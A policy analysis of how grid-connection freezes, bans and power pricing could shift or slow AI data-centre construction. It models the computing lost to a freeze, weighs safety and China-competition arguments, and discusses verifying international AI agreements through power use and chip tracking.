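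Most cryptocurrency mines can't switch to AI. ChinaTechNews' *The Last Cheap Watt* (2026) points out that they usually lack the liquid cooling, fibre, backup equipment and staff that AI needs. The owner also has to find a tenant and raise the money to rebuild. Small mines with weak power connections are unsuitable for AI.

### Why a freeze makes old connections more valuable

When a government stops approving new connections, developers compete for the existing ones. By Epoch AI's figures, a site running 200 MW of AI computing would cost about $1.7 billion a year. With a profit of 10% of revenue, it would make $189 million a year. If a freeze delayed new connections by two years, a developer with an existing connection could earn about $378 million in the meantime. The developer could therefore pay nearly that much extra for the connection and still come out ahead.

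Much of that money would go to whoever already had a grid connection when the freeze began, perhaps a bitcoin miner or the owner of a closed smelter. They have good reason to support a freeze, or at least not to oppose it.

A freeze also moves AI towards old industrial sites, even if officials don't intend it to. If a region has 500 MW of cryptocurrency mines and lets their owners change tenants, it can gain up to 500 MW of AI computing without approving any new connections. To prevent this, officials have to control how customers use their power. British Columbia's dispute with Conifex, which tried to switch its requests from mining to AI, involved this kind of control.

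A grid connection is worth less if its holder may soon lose it. *The Last Cheap Watt* reports that every current mining contract in Paraguay expires on 31 December 2027, and that the state utility has called the date non-negotiable. An AI company is unlikely to put $44 million of equipment per megawatt on a connection it might lose in a year. The utility also asks a 40 MW operator for a deposit of about $4.5 million. That may deter a miner, but at the rates in the American leases, an AI tenant would pay that much rent in about three weeks.

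### Counties, countries and world regions

The table gives a rough judgement of how strongly each instrument can affect where new AI sites are built. The county column covers the choice between places in one country, and the country column covers the choice between neighbouring countries.

| Instrument | County | Country | World region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount | Strong between similar sites | Moderate | Weak |
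| Surcharge | Moderate, mainly for firms with thin margins | Weak | Very weak |
| Rationing or quota | Strong if the cuts are long or the quota is full | Moderate to strong | Weak |
| Connection freeze | Strong, apart from old connections and on-site power | Moderate to strong in small countries | Weak |
| Ban | Very strong | Strong | Weak unless the United States imposes it |

Energy policy works best at the smallest scale, because export controls, data laws and currency are the same on both sides of a county line. A tax break worth 4% of costs, or a grid connection a year sooner, can therefore decide where a developer builds. Companies already plan many of the largest American sites in Texas, the Midwest and the South, where power is easier to get.

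Officials can also attract data centres by offering faster grid connections. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Norris and colleagues that the American grid could supply 76 GW to new data centres if they agreed to reduce their power use for about 22 hours a year. That is more than twice what all the world's AI chips needed at the end of 2025. A utility could offer quick connections where its lines have room and make everyone else wait. An AI company would lose about 0.25% of its yearly running time to the cuts, far less than it would lose in a long queue, and officials wouldn't have to give up any tax revenue.

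Refusing data centres influences which country they are built in more than offering discounts does. Singapore's pause helped send data centres to Johor, while Finland kept attracting Google after withdrawing its tax discount. A country also needs a large enough grid to accept what its neighbours refuse. Epoch AI estimates that 30 GW of AI would use about a quarter of Japan's power generation, half of France's and 90% of Britain's. These countries can host a few very large sites, but no electricity discount would let them host most of the industry.

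Bans on AI data centres would also be easier to enforce than China's mining ban, which many miners escaped by hiding their locations. A gigawatt AI site has rows of outdoor cooling equipment that anyone can find in satellite images.

Energy policy usually matters less than chips and security in determining which region of the world AI is built in. The Gulf is the best example of energy drawing AI to a new region, but its governments also provided large amounts of capital and still needed American chips. If the United States banned new AI data centres on its soil, developers would have to look abroad, and US export licences would do more than foreign electricity prices to determine where they could build.

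## Whether energy policy can slow AI

A ban on bitcoin mining can reduce the supply of new bitcoins for only a few weeks, because the difficulty adjustment soon restores the usual rate however many machines are left. AI has no mechanism that shifts lost output to the remaining machines, so if a 100 MW data centre opens a year late, the world loses a year of its computing. Energy policy could therefore cause a lasting reduction in what AI companies produce, which it has never done with bitcoin.

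Energy policy can slow AI only if it leaves power scarcer than the other things AI companies need. Suppose chipmakers can supply enough chips this year to fill 15 GW of new data centres, and developers have 20 GW of power. If a government withdraws 3 GW, the remaining 17 GW can still run all the chips. If it withdraws 10 GW, a third of the chips will have no power.

### Power, chips or money

Electricity is the tightest limit on American computing capacity, according to *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. Some of the most detailed evidence for this view comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells forecasts of data centre construction. Its *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that American developers will add 21 GW of data centres in 2026 and 84 GW a year by 2030. It expects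 power companies to add barely 15 GW a year of generation that grid operators can count on at peak demand, some of which other customers will need. It estimates that the American grid will run out of spare capacity in 2027. Gas plant developers now wait three to four years for a turbine or a transformer, up from about 18 months.

*Power Is the First AI Policy* (Kennedy, 2026) makes the shortage sound even worse by repeating a widespread claim that nearly half of the 12 GW of American data centres planned for 2026 faced delays or cancellation. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) traces the claim to an April Bloomberg article, which relied on a data firm that expected 12 GW to open during the year but could find only 5 GW under construction.

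Knuhtsen and colleagues, who also work for SemiAnalysis, found from satellite images that the two largest technology companies alone were building more than 5 GW. Most of the supposedly delayed projects were announcements with no equipment on order and often no financing. Over six months, SemiAnalysis changed its forecast for the end of 2026 by about 1% for sites the big technology companies build themselves and by less than 5% for sites they rent. The firm has an interest in calling its rivals' data bad, but its explanation fits what happened in Ohio, where more than half of the utility's queue disappeared once developers had to commit money.

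Energy regulation has caused at least one large delay. Oracle is the customer for a campus in southern New Mexico that would generate all its own power. The developer first applied to run gas turbines as two separate plants, each just below the pollution level at which stricter rules apply. State officials found both too close to the limit, so in April 2026 the developer switched to fuel cells. Fuel cells also need gas, and the state had refused to let the pipeline cross state land. Oracle told investors to expect the campus in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues don't expect it to have power until 2029.

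Anson Ho and three colleagues at Epoch AI argued in *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (December 2025) that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. The SemiAnalysis forecasts partly support them. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect on-site generation to supply well over half of new American data centres from 2028, and they say that buyers got round the turbine shortage far more easily than many had feared. AI companies also tolerate more interruptions than they used to. Many of Meta's AI data centres are meant to run only 99% of the time and have no backup generators, which makes on-site power much cheaper. AI companies can therefore find most of the power they want even when the grid is badly short of capacity.

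If power were the main limit, finished chips would be piling up in warehouses. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that it took about three months to install them after delivery. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that CoreWeave had cut this to weeks by late 2025. These short delays suggest that there was no severe power shortage, though CoreWeave is only one company and firms try to time their orders so that chips arrive when their buildings are ready.

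AI companies may run short of money before they run short of power. Epoch AI estimates that spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, which is about 3% of America's economic output and most of the operating profits of the companies building the most. OpenAI has been roughly quadrupling its computing power each year, partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Once the leading developers have most of those chips, they could keep up that pace only if total spending more than doubled every year. CSIS's earlier study, *The AI Power Surge*, put total spending by 2030 at $2.35 trillion in its most aggressive scenario. At the 2026 rate, companies would spend that much in about two and a half years.

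Grid connections and electrical equipment are probably the main limits on projects due in the next year or two. Over a longer period, chips and money look like firmer limits, because companies keep finding ways to generate power but can't keep doubling trillion-dollar spending indefinitely. Which limit applies matters most for mild policies. If chips are scarcer than power, a surcharge or a slow grid-connection queue will barely change the total amount of AI computing. A national freeze would hold it back whatever the limit had been before.

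### China has the power but not the chips

China is a rough test of how much electricity alone can help an AI industry. Rui Ma, an analyst who toured the country's AI hubs in 2025, said people there treated energy as a given (Fortune, 2025). A forecast quoted by The Daily Star puts China's future renewable output at 5,500 TWh a year, more than 11 times what the country's data centres would need at that time.

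Yet China has far less AI computing than the United States, because it can't make or buy enough advanced chips. Analysts measure computing power in equivalents of the H100, a leading Nvidia chip from 2022. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026, while Nvidia will produce 23 million. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor. American export controls also keep the best chipmaking machines out of China.

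The computers at Huawei's large data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, can draw 170 MW and have the computing capacity of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Publications*. Horinger's computers therefore need about 2.1 kW per H100-equivalent. At that rate, all the AI chips Huawei makes in 2026 would need about 1.8 GW before cooling, or roughly 0.15% of China's electricity generation.

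China's experience shows that plentiful electricity doesn't produce a leading computing industry without chips. This suggests that a government that wants to limit another country's AI should consider its chip supply before its electricity supply. It doesn't show that America could manage without more electricity, since American companies can buy chips but still have to find the power to run them.

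### How much computing a freeze would cost

A simple model gives a sense of scale. It has four inputs:

- g, the data centre capacity a region would have added each year, in gigawatts.
- T, the length of the freeze in years.
- r, the share of the blocked capacity that moves elsewhere.
- L, the relocation lag in years, which is no longer than T.

The model counts lost computing in gigawatt-years. One gigawatt-year is a gigawatt of capacity running for a year.

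Take the projects that don't move. Halfway through the first year, g/2 gigawatts are missing, and the gap widens steadily to gT by the end of the freeze. The average gap is gT/2, so over T years the loss is gT²/2. The projects that do move each open L years late. Their gap widens only until the first of them opens elsewhere, and then stays at gL. Over the whole freeze that comes to g(LT − L²/2). Weighting the two groups by their shares gives:

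capacity lost = g × [(1 − r)T²/2 + r(LT − L²/2)]

With g = 12, T = 2, r = 0.5 and L = 1, the loss is 12 × (1 + 0.75), or 21 gigawatt-years. The next table shows the loss for other illustrative inputs, although the 21 GW used for the whole United States is SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2026. The last column compares the loss with the world's total AI computing, assumed to be 50 GW at the end of 2026.

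| Case | g | T | r | L | Loss in GW-years | Equivalent time for all the world's AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 12 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 21 | 5 months |
| State with few data centres | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 to 2 days |
| Major data centre state | 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 9 days |
| The same state for two years | 3 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 3 weeks |
| Whole United States | 21 | 2 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 41 | 10 months |
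| Whole United States for three years | 21 | 3 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 87 | 21 months |

A one-year freeze in a single state has little effect, because most of the state's projects can open in another state within months. A national freeze causes a larger loss than its size alone would suggest, since developers have fewer places to go and need longer to get there. Extending the American freeze from two years to three more than doubles the loss.

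The national figures include ordinary data centres, so they overstate the loss to AI. But g is growing. If American additions rose steadily from 21 GW in 2026 to 84 GW in 2030, the loss from a freeze over 2027 and 2028 with no relocation would be about 66 gigawatt-years instead of 42.

The model counts the freeze from when new sites stop opening, rather than when officials stop approving them. It also assumes the whole backlog connects on the day the freeze ends. In the first example, 18 GW would be waiting, and utilities couldn't connect that much at once. If they took a year to clear it at a steady rate, the loss would rise from 21 to 30 gigawatt-years.

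### Why AI progress would slow by less

Gigawatt-years measure lost capacity, and several things weaken the link between capacity and the abilities of the best AI models.

If new sites were frozen, owners could still replace the chips in existing ones. At the current pace of improvement, chips two years newer do nearly twice as much with the same power. If owners replaced every two-year-old chip in 25 GW of existing data centres, they would gain about as much computing as 24 GW of new sites would have provided at the old efficiency, which is everything the first example blocks. They wouldn't replace them all, because they would be throwing away expensive hardware, and many old halls can't cool the newest racks. But the chips meant for the blocked sites would have to go elsewhere, and existing sites could take some of them. The computing capacity of the largest single site has been doubling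 every seven months, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, while its power capacity has been doubling every ten months.

The leading companies could also take computing from everyone else. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped AI developers together used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15% to 20%. Much of the rest went to smaller developers and to uses such as choosing which posts and adverts people see. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre belonging to its competitor xAI, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Under a freeze, deals like this would become more common, and companies that couldn't match the price would be the first to lose computing.

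Developers can also choose how to use the computing power they have. Training Grok 4 took about 0.035 gigawatt-years of electricity, so the 21 gigawatt-years lost in the first example would power about 600 such runs. Newer models probably take more, and researchers need a lot of computing power for experiments before the final run. Even so, a company that cared mainly about having the best model could put training first and limit customers' use. That would reduce its income and make the next round of chips harder to pay for.

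Better algorithms also let developers get more from the same chips. Epoch AI expects companies to keep training new models even if their computing power stops growing. Researchers would make slower progress, though, because they test their ideas on the same scarce chips.

Given these adjustments, a two-year national freeze would probably delay the best models by much less than two years. It would have a larger effect on price and availability for people who use AI and for companies outside the top few.

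### The argument for a national freeze

People who support a freeze on safety grounds can accept nearly all of this and still want one. If AI is improving faster than anyone can make it safe, even a delay of several months is worth having, and a freeze would slow the spread of AI through the economy by more than that. It would leave current services running, and it would constrain even the richest companies, which could simply pay a surcharge.

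A freeze is also easy to apply. Officials only have to notice that someone is building a 500 MW data centre, without judging whether a model is dangerous, which experts disagree about. Most of the world's AI computing is in the United States, so that country alone could make a large difference without waiting for a treaty.

Using energy policy to slow AI has a wider base of public support than most AI policies. In a July 2026 poll quoted in Depp's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026), 74% of Pennsylvania voters opposed an AI data centre in their own community. At least one Republican in Congress has backed a moratorium in her own state, and the senior Democrat on the House energy committee has called for a national one, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026). But most of this opposition is about bills, water and noise,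 so it could fade if developers dealt with those problems.

The plan is weakest when the freeze ends. Developers would have spent the time preparing sites and ordering newer chips, so computing capacity could jump within a year or so of the restart. Safety researchers would have gained some months, but society would have less time to adjust to each new generation of models. The freeze is worth much more if governments use it to pass laws or researchers use it to find solutions, and otherwise it mostly postpones the problem.

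### The argument that China would take the lead

Congressional opponents of an American freeze worry that it would cede AI to China. Their strongest argument is about chips. Nvidia would lose its largest market and press hard for permission to sell elsewhere. China has the sites and electricity to use the chips at once, so a freeze could end its one serious shortage, which is of chips. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that three million H200s, an improved version of the H100, would give China more AI computing than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

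Depp argues more broadly that banning a facility doesn't remove the demand for computing, so the facility is built elsewhere and the investment and know-how go there too. This is clearly true of a ban in one county, but less certain for a ban across the United States, because export controls and other countries' smaller grids could make it harder to build abroad.

If the export controls held, China would take a long time to catch up on computing power alone. At the end of 2025 America had about 14 million H100-equivalents, or 72% of the world's AI computing power. If Huawei doubled its output every year, which is faster than Epoch AI thinks likely, it would make a total of about 6 million H100-equivalents from 2026 to 2028, less than half of what America already had before any freeze. Other Chinese companies also make chips, and some developers rent computing abroad or use smuggled hardware,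 so the real gap would be somewhat smaller.

The AI race depends on more than computing power. Chinese developers have stayed close behind with far fewer chips, and a freeze would stop American companies from outspending them. People who think even a narrow Chinese lead would be disastrous have good reason to reject a freeze that depends on export controls surviving years of lobbying. A freeze without the federal bill's limits on chip exports would be much harder to defend.

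### The argument for direct rules on AI

A freeze on new data centres applies regardless of their purpose, so it blocks computers for analysing hospital scans along with those for training a model that could help someone build a weapon. It also does nothing about dangerous models on existing machines. Critics who take the risks seriously would rather regulate the risky activity directly.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements to slow or steer AI. Several set a threshold, an amount of computing above which a training run could be dangerous. Developers might need permission before starting a run above it, and inspectors might check what their chips are doing. Someone training a small medical model would be unaffected.

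Local harms also have more direct remedies. Brookings recommends that communities demand reporting and audits, and that states protect households from higher bills. Depp wants utilities to charge data centres for every cost they cause and remove applicants who miss their deadlines. These proposals are not meant to slow AI and would not slow it much.

Direct rules target the danger more closely, but they are hard to enforce. Regulators have to decide what counts as dangerous and keep up with a technology that changes every few months. Any threshold based on computing power also goes out of date as developers learn to produce the same abilities with less computing, so a law that covers ten companies today may have to cover hundreds in five years.

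Congress could use the federal moratorium to get direct rules on AI. The moratorium would end when certain laws pass, so companies that now lobby against regulation would need it to pass. They might well get weak laws that meet the conditions in name only. Whether the bargain is a good one depends mostly on how far one trusts Congress to hold out for stronger laws.

### States acting together

A data-centre freeze in one state mostly helps neighbouring states. The states that had acted by mid-2026 had little to lose. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, developers had planned less than 5 MW of data-centre capacity in Maine when its legislature voted for a freeze, and the four Indiana counties they list had no data centres.

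In August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered regulators to stop approving grid connections for data centres until the state had completed an audit. Depp reports that requests for about 1,800 projects totalled 474 GW, more than five times the state's record peak demand, and that only 28 of 377 companies answered a state survey about their plans. The audit will probably show that many of these projects aren't real. It may have little effect on the largest real ones, because several developers were already planning Texan sites of 5 GW or more with their own generators.

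In the model, freezes have a larger effect when states act together. Suppose three large states would each add 3 GW a year. If each froze additions for two years while the other two stayed open, and 90% of projects moved within six months, the total loss from the three freezes would be about 9 gigawatt-years. If all three froze additions at once, developers would have to look farther away for sites. If 60% of projects moved after a year, the loss would be about 15 gigawatt-years.

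Such a pact would be hard to hold together, because each member would attract more investment and collect more tax if it left while the others stayed in. States with few data centres could join at little cost but would add little, so the pact would depend on the states with many, which have the most investment and tax revenue to lose.

A regional grid operator could avoid some of this by applying one rule across many states. PJM, the largest American grid operator, covers all or part of 13 states. Its auction to secure generation for 2027–28 left it about 6.5 GW short of its reserve target, so it has its own reasons to be strict. But such a rule wouldn't bind Meta's Ohio campus, which is designed never to connect to PJM's grid, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues.

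### Checking an agreement by its power use

If countries agreed to limit AI, each would want to know whether the others were complying. Large data centres are hard to hide, partly because they use so much electricity. A site with 100,000 H100s draws about 130 MW, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Such a site needs power lines or a power station, and its waste heat shows up on thermal images. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), notes that the transmission lines to aluminium smelters, which use comparable amounts of power, are visible even in public satellite images.

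Smaller sites are much harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres only down to about 10 MW, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s. Below that, a data centre looks like many other buildings, and inspectors would need records from utilities. Epoch AI's public search for large data centres had located sites holding only about 15% of the world's AI chips, though it wasn't looking for small sites and an intelligence agency could find more.

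The search gets harder as chips become more efficient. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the improvement in computing per watt at a factor of about 1.6 a year. At that rate, work that took 130 MW would need about 12 MW after five years, close to the satellite limit. At Epoch AI's lower estimate of 40% a year, the same drop would take seven years.

A developer might also divide a forbidden project among many small sites that share a large industrial customer's power supply. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) estimates how many random inspections would give a 95% chance of finding at least one site. Splitting up a project makes each site less conspicuous but gives inspectors more chances to find one. In a hypothetical case with 20 hidden sites scattered among 10,000 factories, inspectors would have to visit about 1,400 factories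 to reach 95%. With only five hidden sites, they would have to visit about 4,500.

Inspectors may be able to deter cheating with much less than a 95% chance of detecting it. By the reasoning in that study, a rational government cheats only if its gain multiplied by the chance of escaping detection exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. If the penalty is four times the gain, a 20% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. The difficulty is finding a penalty that a powerful country would actually suffer.

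Electricity records also come from the country under inspection, whose officials may ignore violations. The illegal bitcoin mines still running in China draw an estimated 2.5 GW, enough for nearly two million H100s. Electricity generated on site doesn't pass through the utility's meter, so inspectors would have to compare the fuel a power plant uses with the electricity it sells.

A power meter can reveal that a country has opened a 500 MW site during a freeze, but even an accurate one can't by itself show whether an approved site is being used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. For that, the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare combine power readings with cameras, network monitoring and repeat runs of the work a developer says it has done. Control over power also offers a crude last resort, because an operator can switch off every chip in a building from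 one place.

New chips are easier to track than electricity. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all advanced processors, three firms make high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory to an approved site, they would need power records and satellite images mainly to find chips sold before the agreement and to check that countries had declared all their data centres.
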